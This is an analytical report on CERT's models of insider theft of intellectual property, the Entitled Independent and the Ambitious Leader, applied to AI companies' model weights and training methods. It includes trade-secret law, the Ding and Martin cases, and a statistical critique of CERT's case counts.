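# Entitled Independents and Ambitious Leaders in insider theft of intellectual property

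## What insider theft of intellectual property is, and what AI developers have to lose

Insider theft of intellectual property occurs when someone takes confidential information from an organisation that trusted them with access to it. An engineer might copy source code before leaving for a rival, or a sales manager might take the customer list. Companies that build advanced AI hold unusually valuable information of this kind, which raises the practical question of whether an insider who takes their most valuable work is more likely to be an employee acting alone or the head of a group.

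An employee who takes only the files he already works with gives his employer few signs before his last weeks in the job. A group leaves more evidence because it has to recruit members and widen its access.

Much of the vocabulary for discussing insider theft comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense sponsors. CERT's researchers have collected cases of malicious insiders since 2002, and the US Secret Service paid for the original work. By the time of CERT's 2012 book, *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, the collection held more than 700 cases, all involving insiders found guilty in US courts, according to CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*.

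CERT defines an insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's systems or data. Intellectual property means the intangible assets an organisation creates, owns and needs for its mission. This is broader than patents and copyrights, and CERT's cases include source code, product designs, formulas, business plans and customer lists.

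Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, define the crime as an insider's intentional misuse of authorised access to steal confidential or proprietary information. CERT's later, broader definition of insider threat, as in Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), also includes people who do harm by accident. A researcher who accidentally reveals a training method over dinner would fall under the 2022 definition but not the 2011 one.

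Many employers ask staff to sign an IP agreement, which states that the employer owns what the employee produces or handles. An employee who signs one and later takes the work does so despite clear notice that it is not his.

### Four classes of crime and two patterns of theft

CERT sorts its cases into IT sabotage, fraud, theft of intellectual property and national security espionage. Moore and colleagues modelled these crimes separately because the people who commit them behave differently and different measures stop them.

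Insiders who steal intellectual property differ from those who commit sabotage. According to CERT's *Chapter 1. Overview* in the 2012 book, the saboteur is typically a technical user with privileged access, such as a system administrator, who wants revenge for something that went wrong at work. In the book's chapter on intellectual property, CERT reports that most of the thieves are current scientists, engineers, programmers or salespeople. They take material that they use in their normal work, usually in the office and during working hours. Most want a business advantage, in a new job or a company of their own. Very few mean to sell what they take, though CERT's researchers had expected money to be the motive. The researchers found no system administrators among the thieves, but they concede that administrators may be stealing without being caught.

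Intellectual property theft is harder for an employer to detect in advance than sabotage. A saboteur has to make preparations that an employer can spot, perhaps planting malicious code or creating a hidden account. Someone who copies files he is entitled to open looks like he is doing his job until he moves them to a memory stick or emails them. In CERT's cases, almost three-quarters of intellectual property thieves had authorised access to what they took when they took it, compared with 31% of insiders across all types of crime. A single model of "the malicious insider" would obscure that difference.

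CERT found one distinct pattern in almost all its sabotage cases. For theft of intellectual property it found two, which overlap.

The Entitled Independent acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. He often feels the work is rightfully his, so he plans little and seldom tries to hide the theft.

An Ambitious Leader is someone inside or outside the organisation who recruits or guides insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as founding a rival firm or helping a foreign company. These thefts take more planning and deception, partly because the leader often cannot access everything he wants by himself.

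Moore and colleagues arrived at both patterns through long group discussion of 48 cases, all of them crimes committed and prosecuted in the United States, and they warn that nobody can generalise from the findings with any confidence. CERT's wider collection has the same problem because it contains only detected incidents, most of which led to legal action, as CERT's researchers caution in the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019). The data therefore exclude undetected thieves, who may be the ones who matter most to an AI company.

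### How to read a loop diagram

CERT drew each pattern as a diagram using system dynamics, a method for studying how a complex situation changes over time when its causes affect one another. Moore and colleagues valued the method for difficult management problems, where the best efforts to fix something can make it worse.

In the diagrams, arrows connect short phrases that each name something that can rise or fall, such as an insider's concern over being caught. The thing at an arrow's tail influences the thing at its head. A solid arrow means the two move in the same direction, and a dashed arrow means they move in opposite directions.

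A chain of arrows that leads back to where it began is a loop. In a reinforcing loop, which CERT labels with an R and a number, a change leads to more change in the same direction. In a savings account, for example, a bigger balance earns more interest, which makes the balance bigger still. The loop also works downwards, so if the owner withdraws half the money, the interest shrinks too.

A balancing loop, labelled B, counteracts change. With a heater and thermostat, for example, more heating makes the room warmer (a solid arrow), and a warmer room makes the thermostat cut the heating (a dashed arrow), so the room settles near the chosen temperature. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of dashed arrows and reinforcing otherwise.

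In CERT's models of theft, an employee's sense of entitlement grows through reinforcing loops, and the fear of getting caught is part of a balancing loop. The arrows in the models show only the direction of an influence. An employer cannot use an arrow from dissatisfaction to theft to estimate how many dissatisfied employees steal, or to judge whether the effect is large enough to worry about. Moore and colleagues present the models as hypotheses, and expected that further validation, perhaps by simulation, would need richer data than they had.

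### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two US federal crimes, both concerning trade secrets. Information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide to the Act, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), courts deciding whether the measures were reasonable consider factors such as limits on access and confidentiality agreements. A confidentiality agreement that an employee signed when hired can therefore later be used as evidence against him.

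The U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832*, on trade secret theft, and *Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1831*, on economic espionage, have three requirements in common and differ on the rest. For both crimes, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant took, copied or passed on the information without the owner's authorisation, that he knew it was proprietary, and that it was in fact a trade secret.

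| | Trade secret theft | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, a body it controls or an agent acting for it; knowing that it will benefit is enough |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know that it will follow | No proof needed |
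| Link to interstate or foreign commerce | Required | Not required |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Standard maximum fine for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |

Neither crime requires that anyone actually benefit. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same penalties as the completed offence, and knowingly receiving a stolen trade secret is also a crime. An Ambitious Leader who never accesses the victim's computers can therefore face the same charge as the recruit who does the copying.

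The law is less clear about what people carry in their heads. The Justice Department has argued that an employee can steal a trade secret by memorising it, the Congressional Research Service notes. But the department also accepts that the Act does not reach people who use knowledge, skill and abilities they developed lawfully. For a researcher moving between AI companies, much may depend on whether his knowledge counts as a memorised trade secret or as lawfully developed skill.

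Proving a benefit to a foreign government can be difficult even when the theft is well established. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft for stealing thousands of pages of confidential information, some of it about the systems Google uses to train large AI models. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

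In an earlier ruling, reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria held that the government did not need to show that a foreign state had sponsored or coordinated the theft, but it did need to show that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. According to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. Ding is appealing the rest of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

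The legal category of economic espionage is therefore narrower than CERT's category, which covers all thefts meant to help a foreign government or private company. A theft is economic espionage only if a prosecutor can tie it to a foreign government.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

AI developers can lose source code and business plans like any other technology firm. They can also lose model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which make up the finished system together with the code that runs them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused on weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* because they bring together everything that makes an advanced model hard to produce: computing power, training data and improvements in method. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of graphics chips, similarly says that weights hold this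 investment in "a compact, executable form".

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can skip the training. According to RAND, the only other things he would need are enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. He might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Anyone who holds a copy of a trained model can run it without paying the much larger cost of training it, which the developer has already paid. RAND's figures from 2024 are out of date as prices, but they illustrate the difference. They put the reported cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes). At those rates, the money spent on training would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens.

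Even at that small cost, running the model requires chips and staff who can keep a very large model working on them. Without these, the person who took the file can do little with it, except perhaps pass it on. A stolen copy also stays the same unless someone trains it further, while the original developer moves on to the next model.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the term to methods from every stage of a model's life. A developer might find a better architecture or a new way to clean training data. After the main training, it might use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves the model's behaviour using people's ratings of its answers. Other insights make the finished model cheaper to run. From 2012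 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

A stolen insight helps a thief build better models in each new generation, but it does not give him a working one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of training models with human feedback. A rival who had obtained the technique before its publication could have improved every language model he went on to train. Because he would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train one, a stolen insight is worth far more to a well-funded laboratory than to a lone employee with a laptop.

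Weights are a large file on a company's servers, and RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require staff to have free access to the whole file. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. They range from tens of thousands of lines of code to a few sentences that someone could overhear at a party.

A researcher who wants to take a training method to a new employer may need no help, because he already knows it. He could need help to take a model's weights, though, if the company has divided access so that no one person can copy them. Moore and colleagues found that the more an employer divides access, the more planning and participants a theft needs. An employee who might have acted alone would then have to find accomplices or give up.

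## CERT's coded cases of people who took work alone

CERT's account of employees who steal alone is based on 27 prosecuted cases. Moore and colleagues used them in 2011 to build the Entitled Independent model, which traces how someone who joined an employer keen to contribute ends up leaving with its files. The case records support parts of the model, but they offer only indirect evidence of the entitlement it is named for, the employee's belief that the work is his to take.

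### How the researchers chose and sorted the cases

CERT's researchers published the model twice. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues analysed 35 cases in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (2009), and the 2011 version covered 48. Both versions included only US crimes that were prosecuted in US courts and had enough information available to understand what had happened. The researchers found cases through public reporting, then searched legal databases for court records, and news databases and Google for press coverage.

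CERT's wider collection began with 150 case files from the US Secret Service, covering crimes of every type between 1996 and 2002. The joint team reviewed and coded these files and carried out interviews, according to *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009). CERT then added about 100 cases from 2003 to 2007.

CERT's analysts coded each case by using its records to answer a fixed list of questions. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) lists some of what they recorded: how the insider behaved with coworkers, whether the job had disappointed him, any evidence of planning or deception, and who else took part. The analysts had investigators' notes and interviews for some cases, but for others they had only press reports, which often leave out how the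 theft was done. CERT's database computes a rough quality score for each case to show analysts which files need more work.

Specialists in behaviour and in computer security, including a clinical psychologist, discussed the cases together and chose the two scenarios that seemed to explain them best. In 2011 they classed 27 cases as Entitled Independents and 21 as Ambitious Leaders. Neither version reports a test of whether a second group of readers would sort the cases the same way. Moore and colleagues accept that other readings are possible and invited other researchers to check theirs.

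CERT warns against generalising from the cases, so it offers the models mainly as a way to understand the circumstances around a theft. The sample leaves out two groups of people, and each omission limits what an employer can learn from the percentages.

The sample includes only convicted thieves. *Deriving Candidate Technical Controls and Indicators of Insider Attack from Socio-Technical Models* (Hanley, 2011) cites a survey in which 72% of organisations that had suffered a malicious insider incident dealt with it internally, without involving the police. Their reasons included a lack of evidence (35%), an inability to identify the culprit (29%) and fear of bad publicity (15%). Hanley concedes that the insiders in CERT's collection may have ended up in court because they were less effective than the others. CERT describes the Entitled Independent as hasty and open, but such thieves are easier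 to catch, so they would probably make up most of a sample of convicts even if most lone thieves were careful.

The sample also leaves out employees who stole nothing, so CERT had no comparison group. Moore and colleagues found that a third of the Entitled Independents had expressed dissatisfaction with their jobs. If a third of all departing engineers do the same, an employer can't use dissatisfaction to pick out the thieves.

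### Who the thieves were and what they took

Moore and colleagues profile the insiders in an appendix to the 2011 paper, combining the two classes. Of these insiders, 92% were men and 56% held technical jobs. Three-quarters still worked for the victim at the time of the theft, and 65% had by then accepted a job elsewhere or started a competing company. Almost three-quarters had authorised access to what they took, and none relied on administrator privileges.

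Insiders targeted software or source code in 31% of cases, product information such as designs and formulas in another 31%, business plans in 17% and customer data in 15%. About 19% of the insiders colluded with at least one other insider, and people outside the organisation recruited 25% of them.

Security software played little part in exposing these thefts. Non-technical employees discovered 72% of the thefts for which the researchers could tell who made the discovery. Customers and coworkers reported suspicions, and sometimes the sudden appearance of a new competitor revealed the theft. Employers found out about some thefts only because the thief used the material where others could see it. They would not see an engineer quietly applying a stolen AI training method inside a new employer's systems.

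The profile changed as CERT added cases. Cappelli and colleagues had earlier examined 24 thefts for business advantage. All 24 thieves were men, 71% held technical posts and the rest worked in sales. Authorised access was also more common in this earlier set, at 88%, and the only thieves without it were former employees. A few new cases can change a percentage substantially in samples this small.

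### The Entitled Independent model, step by step

The model begins with an employee who wants to contribute. He puts time into his group's work and helps produce something, perhaps a program or a list of clients. Most of his colleagues do the same without concluding that the results belong to them. According to Moore and colleagues, the future thief differs because he is already disposed to feel entitled. The more he contributes, the more entitled he feels to what the group produces, which encourages him to contribute still more (reinforcing loop R1).

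In another reinforcing loop, R2, an employee who concentrates on one piece of software may come to feel that he owns it, especially if he thinks his part in it was crucial. This sense of ownership makes him feel even more entitled. Praise can also increase entitlement. One of the researchers met an employee at significant risk who had heard that his efforts had saved the company "millions of dollars". The researchers thought the compliment had added to his sense of entitlement, though they also regard positive feedback as good management.

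Of the 27 Entitled Independents, 20 (74%) took material from their own area of responsibility, but only 10 (37%) had helped to develop it. In a few cases the evidence of entitlement was extreme. One man, who had copied and marketed his employer's critical software, wrote a long manuscript insisting that he was innocent and that everyone at the trial had lied.

Moore and colleagues support the idea that personality matters by citing a review of 44 studies from the 1990s, which found that conscientiousness and agreeableness predicted workplace deviance. This makes a role for personality plausible. But the studies covered general deviance, absenteeism, accidents and staff turnover, so they offer little direct support for a specific tendency to feel entitled to an employer's files.

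The employer then turns down a request, often for a raise, a promotion or a move to another location. The threat of layoffs can have a similar effect. The employee becomes dissatisfied, less loyal and less eager to contribute, and often starts looking for another job. Moore and colleagues found expressed dissatisfaction in nine of the 27 cases (33%). After his employer denied him a raise, one insider stole the company's client database and, as he left, threatened to put the company out of business. Most of the 27 cases have no record of expressed dissatisfaction, so a refused request is at most one of several routes to theft.

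In the diagram, dissatisfaction makes the employee less willing to contribute. By the logic of R1, contributing less should make him feel less entitled. The account is consistent only if the entitlement he has already built up lasts after he stops trying, and a diagram of simple arrows cannot show that.

A job offer usually leads the employee to act on his wish to take information. His desire to take it grows once he plans to join a competitor, and his dissatisfaction and sense of entitlement strengthen it. A competitor's proposal can prompt this. In a third of the cases, the insider used what he took to get a new job or to help his new employer.

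The timing fits this account fairly well. Fifty-two percent of the Entitled Independents stole information within a month of resigning. A third had been planning the theft for more than a month before they left, but only 19% had begun stealing that early.

Hanley built a demonstration alert around this pattern, using the 2009 finding that 65% of all the insiders, including leaders, stole within a month of resigning. A search tool retrieved the emails a departing employee had sent in the previous 30 days, so security staff could look for attachments sent to a competitor. This could cut millions of messages to a handful. However, Hanley had not tried the alert on a working company network and warned that it might raise many false alarms. How often it would be wrong depends on how many departing employees steal, which CERT's cases cannot show.

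As the employee's desire to steal grows, so does the chance that he will steal and be noticed. Fear of being caught should then make him hesitate, which is the balancing loop B1. Moore and colleagues saw little of this fear among the Entitled Independents. They suggest this is because people disposed to feel entitled tend to overestimate their own abilities and underestimate everyone else's. They admit that they cannot tell how many other employees fear has deterred, since their data contain only people who stole and were caught. B1 is a sensible guess about human behaviour, but its strength cannot be estimated from these cases.

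In the last loop, R3, deception emboldens an employee to steal because lying about his plans makes him worry less about discovery. One insider told his manager that he had no job to go to, although he had already told a coworker about his new post at a competitor. Such lies make a theft harder to anticipate, but they can also expose it. If the manager and the coworker had compared what he told them, the employer would have had a warning.

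Only six of the 27 cases (22%) involved explicit attempts at deception. Moore and colleagues suggest that the others felt so entitled that they saw no need for it. There are at least two simpler explanations. An employee who copies files he is allowed to open has little to hide, and in 2009 Moore and colleagues found that 67% of the Entitled Independents had authorised access to everything they took. Lone thieves who hid their thefts well may also never have reached a courtroom.

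### How strong is the evidence for entitlement?

CERT could seldom ask the insiders how entitled they had felt. Moore and colleagues say in both versions that the degree of entitlement is hard to quantify without group interview data. In 2009 they had feedback from "a small sample of subjects", and in 2011 they mentioned interviews "in a number of cases", without saying how many. For everyone else, they relied on two facts in the case file that might indicate entitlement: whether the insider had helped develop what he took, and whether he had signed an IP agreement. In 2011, at least one of these was true of 60% of the Entitled Independents, or about 16 of the 27.

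Having built something is reasonable but indirect evidence that a person feels it is his. A signed IP agreement is much harder to interpret, because it shows that the employer had told him who owned the work. He may have taken it anyway because he thought his moral claim outweighed the contract, or he may have known it was not his, which is the opposite of entitlement. An employee who never signed anything has a better excuse for believing the work is his, but under CERT's measure he counts as entitled only if he helped to develop it.

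The two proxies also overlapped less than Moore and colleagues suggest in their summary. Ten of the 27 insiders had helped to develop what they took, and 11 had signed an IP agreement. If about 16 met at least one of these conditions, only about five met both, which is less than a fifth of the group. The summary says that well over half of the insiders appeared to feel entitled because of their direct part in developing the information, despite having signed an IP agreement.

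Ten people (37%) took information just in case they ever needed it, with no specific plan. Entitlement might explain this, since someone who thinks of his files as his own may keep copies without much thought, but habit or caution would explain it just as well. These people also fit awkwardly into CERT's definition of the Entitled Independent, who takes information to a new job or a side business.

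Among Ambitious Leaders, 62% had helped to create the material, a higher share than among those who stole alone, so this does not set the lone thief apart either.

The true figures could be higher than the ones CERT published. The 2011 percentages for Entitled Independents match counts out of the full 27, except for the 60%, which matches no whole number of people. This suggests that the researchers treated a missing fact as a "no", as might happen if a case rested on a press report that left out who wrote the stolen code. If so, 37% is a minimum for the share who had helped to develop what they took, and 33% is a minimum for the share who were dissatisfied.

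Whom an employer should watch depends on why these thefts happen. If a sense of ownership drives them, an AI company should worry most about the researchers who invented its training methods. If access and a new job are enough, it should worry about the much larger group of people who use those methods and are about to leave. CERT's figures give more support to access, because twice as many Entitled Independents took material from their own area of work as had helped to create it. A sense of ownership probably still mattered for some of the ten who had built what they took.

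### What changed between 2009 and 2011

The evidence for entitlement weakened as the sample grew. The share of Entitled Independents who met at least one of the two proxies fell from nearly 75% to 60%, mostly because fewer of them had helped develop what they took.

| Entitled Independents who | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| helped to develop what they took | about half | 37% |
| had signed an IP agreement | 44% | 41% |
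| met at least one of these two conditions | nearly 75% | 60% |
| took material from their own area of work | almost all | 74% |
| expressed dissatisfaction | 39% | 33% |
| took information just in case | 44% | 37% |
| stole within a month of resigning | 56% | 52% |

Moore and colleagues did not give the number of Entitled Independents in 2009, but they put it at half of the 35 cases, and the percentages fit a group of 18. If all 18 stayed in the class, the 2011 version added nine. Only about one of those nine would have helped develop what he took, and about three would have signed an IP agreement. The added cases may have been different, but every share in the table fell, including those unrelated to entitlement, which could also happen if the newer case files held less information.

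A change in the rules for choosing cases further complicates the comparison. In 2009 the researchers excluded people who stole mainly for money, but they dropped that restriction in 2011. The larger sample includes a few insiders who sold what they took, though the paper reports these sales only in the Ambitious Leader class.

The researchers' wording was more careful in some places in 2011 than in 2009. They had presented entitlement as an "observation" that the figures supported, but now called it a "hypothesis", and they wrote that insiders "appeared to feel" entitled rather than "felt" entitled. Yet the share of insiders they described this way rose from half to well over half, while the share who had helped to develop the material fell.

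Some of the 2009 figures contradict one another. Moore and colleagues open their account of the Entitled Independent by stating that 80% had no specific plans to use the information, but on the next page they give the figure as 44%. They also report that almost all the insiders in each class took material from their own area of work, but their conclusion gives 74% for the two classes together. The 2011 version omits the 80% figure and puts the share of Entitled Independents with no specific plans at 37%.

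## CERT's coded cases of leaders and recruits

CERT classed the other 21 of its 48 cases as Ambitious Leaders. Its model for these cases adds to the one for lone thieves the work of planning the theft, reaching files that one person cannot open and keeping recruits committed. Moore and colleagues argue that this activity gives an employer more chances to notice. The argument is plausible, but the case counts support it only weakly, partly because the definition of a leader already implies some of the difference between leaders and lone thieves.

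### Leaders inside and outside the company

One leader, the head of the public finance department at a securities firm, organised his employees to collect documents to take to a competitor. Over one weekend he sent the head of the sales department a resignation letter for himself and each recruit, and they all started work at the competitor the following week. An employer that starts monitoring people when they resign would have had about two days to monitor this group. Moore and colleagues do not say whether the recruits needed persuading, or whether any of them supplied files their boss could not open himself.

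In another case the leader was an outsider with a fictitious company. He recruited an employee who was looking for a new job, and the employee sent him large amounts of proprietary information by email, post and commercial carrier.

According to Moore and colleagues, insiders in this class acted because a leader promised them greater rewards, and dissatisfaction had little to do with it. Only two of the 21 cases (10%) contained signs of dissatisfaction, against nine of the 27 Entitled Independents (33%). The researchers therefore say that the leader model begins as the lone thief's model does, but without dissatisfaction. They keep the sense of entitlement. (The full diagram at the end of their paper still includes dissatisfaction.)

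In 11 cases (52%), the insiders had specific plans to use what they took to develop a competing product or attract the victim's clients. In eight (38%), they were working with a competitor to help a new employer, and in two (10%), they sold the information to a competitor.

Despite the name, most Ambitious Leader cases probably did not involve a team of employees. Across all 48 cases, only about 19% of the insiders colluded with another insider, which is roughly nine cases. Even if all nine were leader cases, the other 12 leader cases had a single insider. People outside the organisation recruited the insider in 25% of the 48 cases, or 12. All 21 leader cases may therefore have had either a fellow insider or an outside recruiter, but the researchers do not say so.

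CERT also uses the term "recruitment" loosely. In 12 cases the insider meant to benefit a foreign company or government, and CERT counts that intent as implicit recruitment. An employee could therefore be classed as a leader even if nobody had asked him to steal anything. An employer that looks only for groups of staff plotting together would miss many of the thefts CERT puts in this class.

### Planning and the risk of discovery

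In 15 of the 21 leader cases (71%), the insider was planning the theft a month or more before leaving. In nine (43%), the insider had begun stealing by then. One woman made plans with a competitor abroad and sent it documents for almost two years before she resigned.

Insiders created a new business in nine cases, coordinated with a competing organisation in nine, and collected information ahead of the main theft in eight. Any of these activities might leave evidence that an employer could find, such as a company registration or a series of emails to a rival.

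CERT represents this risk as a balancing loop, B2. In the lone thief's model, the fear of being caught comes from the theft itself (loop B1). B2 adds a fear caused by the preparations. The more someone plans, the more opportunities his employer has to find out, and the more he worries about discovery, which should make him less keen to go on. As with B1, CERT cannot tell from its cases how often this happens.

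Lying can reduce that worry. Nine of the leader cases (43%) involved explicit deception, compared with six of the Entitled Independents (22%). Moore and colleagues conclude that R3, the loop in which deception emboldens the thief, is "twice as strong" for leaders. The figures do not support this, because they show only that deception was about twice as common among leaders and don't measure how much it emboldened anyone. In 2009, when 34% of leader cases involved deception, Moore and colleagues had called the loop only slightly stronger.

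The researchers also connect deception with IP agreements. In one case, the employer asked a departing insider whether he had returned all its software and proprietary information, as his agreement required. He lied, and later used the stolen software to develop and market a competing product abroad. Moore and colleagues found only a few leader cases in which the insider had signed an agreement but did not deceive anyone. They suggest that an employer that makes its concern about theft widely known may push thieves into lying, and that it can then look for the lies as well as the theft.

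The paper later extends this hypothesis to everyone who steals intellectual property, but it fits the Entitled Independents poorly. Eleven of them had signed an agreement and only six used deception, so at least five signed and then took the work without explicitly lying.

### Divided access and the need for help

CERT's most practical hypothesis, from Moore and colleagues, is that the more an employer separates privileges, "the more planning, participation, and coordination are needed" to commit the theft.

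Their main evidence is that in 11 of the 21 leader cases (52%) the lead insider was authorised to access only part of the target information and had to take steps to get the rest. In 18 of the 21, the insider stole from his own area of work. In at least eight cases, therefore, the insider must have both taken material from his own area and sought something beyond his authorised access.

An insider can sometimes get more access by asking for it. The woman who sent documents abroad asked her supervisor to assign her to a special project where she could see highly sensitive information. The request would have looked like ordinary ambition. A few weeks later she left the country with a company laptop and numerous documents.

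The other method is to recruit someone who already has the access. Moore and colleagues call this the primary means by which leaders reach more information, though in 2009 they called it "a primary means". The stronger wording is hard to reconcile with their own numbers, because a second insider took part in at most nine leader cases, while the lead insider lacked full access in 11. Some leaders may also have recruited colleagues for reasons unrelated to access. For example, the head of public finance may simply have wanted to bring a working department to his new employer.

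Leaders and lone thieves also overlap in whether they had authorised access to everything they took. In 2009, Moore and colleagues described a "stark contrast" between leaders and lone thieves, 67% of whom had such access. The other third did not, but still acted mainly alone. The share of leaders who lacked full access is uncertain, because the 2009 paper gives it as 55% in one place and 69% in another.

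The scale of the leader's ambition could instead explain the pattern. Someone who wants to found a competing company may want the source code, the price list and the customers' names, which different people look after in most firms. He could therefore lack access to some of what he wants, and need accomplices to get it, even if his employer had divided access no more than any other firm.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare employers that divide access a lot with those that divide it a little, and count abandoned thefts as well as completed ones. CERT's cases included only thefts that were completed and prosecuted, and the papers contain no measure of how each employer divided access.

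Part of the hypothesis hardly needs data. If a thief holds half of what he wants to steal and a colleague holds the rest, he must do something extra to get the other half. But he may not need a partner, because he could ask for a transfer, borrow a password or trick the colleague into sending the file. Similarly, if an AI company requires two people to approve any copy of its model weights, a thief needs an accomplice only if he cannot get the second approval by similar means.

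### How a recruit becomes committed

The model's last addition is a reinforcing loop, R4. As an insider puts time and resources into the plan, he becomes more committed to the competitor or side business, which leads him to invest more. Moore and colleagues base this loop on the sunk cost effect, a tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Psychologists have studied the effect in experiments, but Moore and colleagues say they cannot be sure it occurred in their cases.

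They also mention social reasons for a recruit to stay in: other people are relying on him to do his part, he faces the same punishment as the leader once he has taken part, and an outside leader can blackmail him.

In their one example, a job-hunter met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business, apparently the same fictitious company as before. She was reluctant to send anything confidential at first, but as the friendship grew and the requests continued, she seemed unable to stop herself from sending more.

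CERT names nobody, but the story closely resembles the one in *United States v. Stephen R. Martin*, a federal appeals court opinion by Chief Judge Torruella (2000). Caryn Camp was a chemist at IDEXX, a company in Maine that makes veterinary products, and Stephen Martin was a scientist in California. One detail fits less well, which is that Martin's company was at least real enough to have once proposed a research project to IDEXX. If this is CERT's case, the court's opinion is a rare chance to check how the researchers read their files.

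Camp was bored with her job in January 1998 when she sent her CV to Martin's company. He replied immediately and praised her credentials. Partly at his encouragement, she got permission from IDEXX to spend her free time learning about regulatory affairs, which was outside her job. By April they were writing often about their families, her future job and IDEXX's weaknesses.

Martin first explicitly asked Camp for information on 1 May. Three days later she sent him internal memoranda that she thought might be confidential. The next day she regretted it and promised to "send no more dirty secrets", and he answered that he wanted only public information. But she kept sending him material, and in July she posted two large packages, which included operating manuals, research data and a sales binder. Before she left IDEXX he asked her to "absorb as much information, physically and intellectually,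 as you can".

This is the kind of escalation that R4 describes, but sunk costs are only one possible cause. Camp called herself a spy and wrote that she was "liking this spy business way too much". She had also become fond of Martin and hoped to work for him. Yet in her last days at IDEXX she was talking to headhunters, which suggests that seven months of emails had not fully committed her to his plans. The court's account mentions no threat of blackmail.

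The case also complicates CERT's account of motive, because reward and dissatisfaction worked together. Torruella calls Camp "dissatisfied", and she was looking for another job before she had heard of any reward from Martin. The promise of a better job appealed to her when she already disliked the one she had. She may be one of the two people in the leader class whom CERT recorded as showing dissatisfaction.

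Camp agreed to testify against Martin as part of a plea agreement. The jury acquitted Martin on seven counts but convicted him of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and other crimes. On appeal, Martin argued that he and Camp had never agreed to steal anything, but the court upheld the convictions. Judge Torruella held that a tacit agreement is enough and that a jury could infer one from what the two wrote and did, so a leader who only asks questions and gives compliments can still be guilty of conspiracy.

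### Comparing the two classes

Moore and colleagues published percentages for both classes but no statistical tests. The table below converts the percentages into counts, which reproduce the paper's figures for all 48 cases. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as unusual as the one in each row, estimated with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

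| Insiders who | Entitled Independents (of 27) | Ambitious Leaders (of 21) | Likelihood by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| showed signs of job dissatisfaction | 9 (33%) | 2 (10%) | 8% |
| disregarded an IP agreement | 11 (41%) | 10 (48%) | 77% |
| planned more than a month before leaving | 9 (33%) | 15 (71%) | 2% |
| stole within their own area of work | 20 (74%) | 18 (86%) | 48% |
| had helped to develop what they took | 10 (37%) | 13 (62%) | 14% |
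| began stealing more than a month before leaving | 5 (19%) | 9 (43%) | 11% |
| stole within a month of resigning | 14 (52%) | 13 (62%) | 56% |
| used explicit deception | 6 (22%) | 9 (43%) | 21% |

The row on planning shows how the test works. The insider planned more than a month ahead in 24 of the 48 cases. If planning had nothing to do with which class a case belonged to, 21 cases drawn at random would include an average of 10.5 with early planning, but the 21 leader cases include 15.

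There are C(24, *k*) × C(24, 21 − *k*) ways to deal exactly *k* marked cards into the pile, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Dividing by C(48, 21), the number of possible piles, gives the probability of that result. The probabilities for 15 or more marked cards add up to 0.95%. A pile with six or fewer would be just as lopsided in the other direction, and including those piles doubles the total to 1.9%. Researchers commonly treat anything under 5% as unlikely to be luck, and the result for planning meets that threshold.

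A larger share of leaders than of other insiders had helped develop the work they stole (62% against 37%), but the difference is not statistically significant. Of the 48 insiders, 23 had helped develop the stolen work. If those 23 were distributed at random, about ten would be leaders, and the actual number was 13. Chance would produce a gap at least that unusual about one time in seven.

The difference in dissatisfaction is also not significant at the 5% level, although Moore and colleagues call dissatisfaction the primary difference between the motives of the two classes. Of the table's eight rows, only planning shows a significant difference. If no real differences existed and the rows were independent, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as a third.

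A more serious difficulty is that CERT's researchers chose the classes after reading the files, including whatever these contained about planning, rather than assigning cases at random. They would naturally have seen an elaborate plot as the work of a leader. This is a little like dividing a crowd into tall and short people by eye and then testing whether the tall group is taller. The test will find a difference because of how the crowd was sorted.

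Part of the difference also follows from the definition of a leader. A leader case has to involve recruitment, and recruiting people takes planning, as Moore and colleagues acknowledged in 2009. The finding that leaders plan more is therefore less informative than it appears from the 2% figure. Whether the insider helped develop the stolen work is a more informative comparison, because the definition doesn't require it, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

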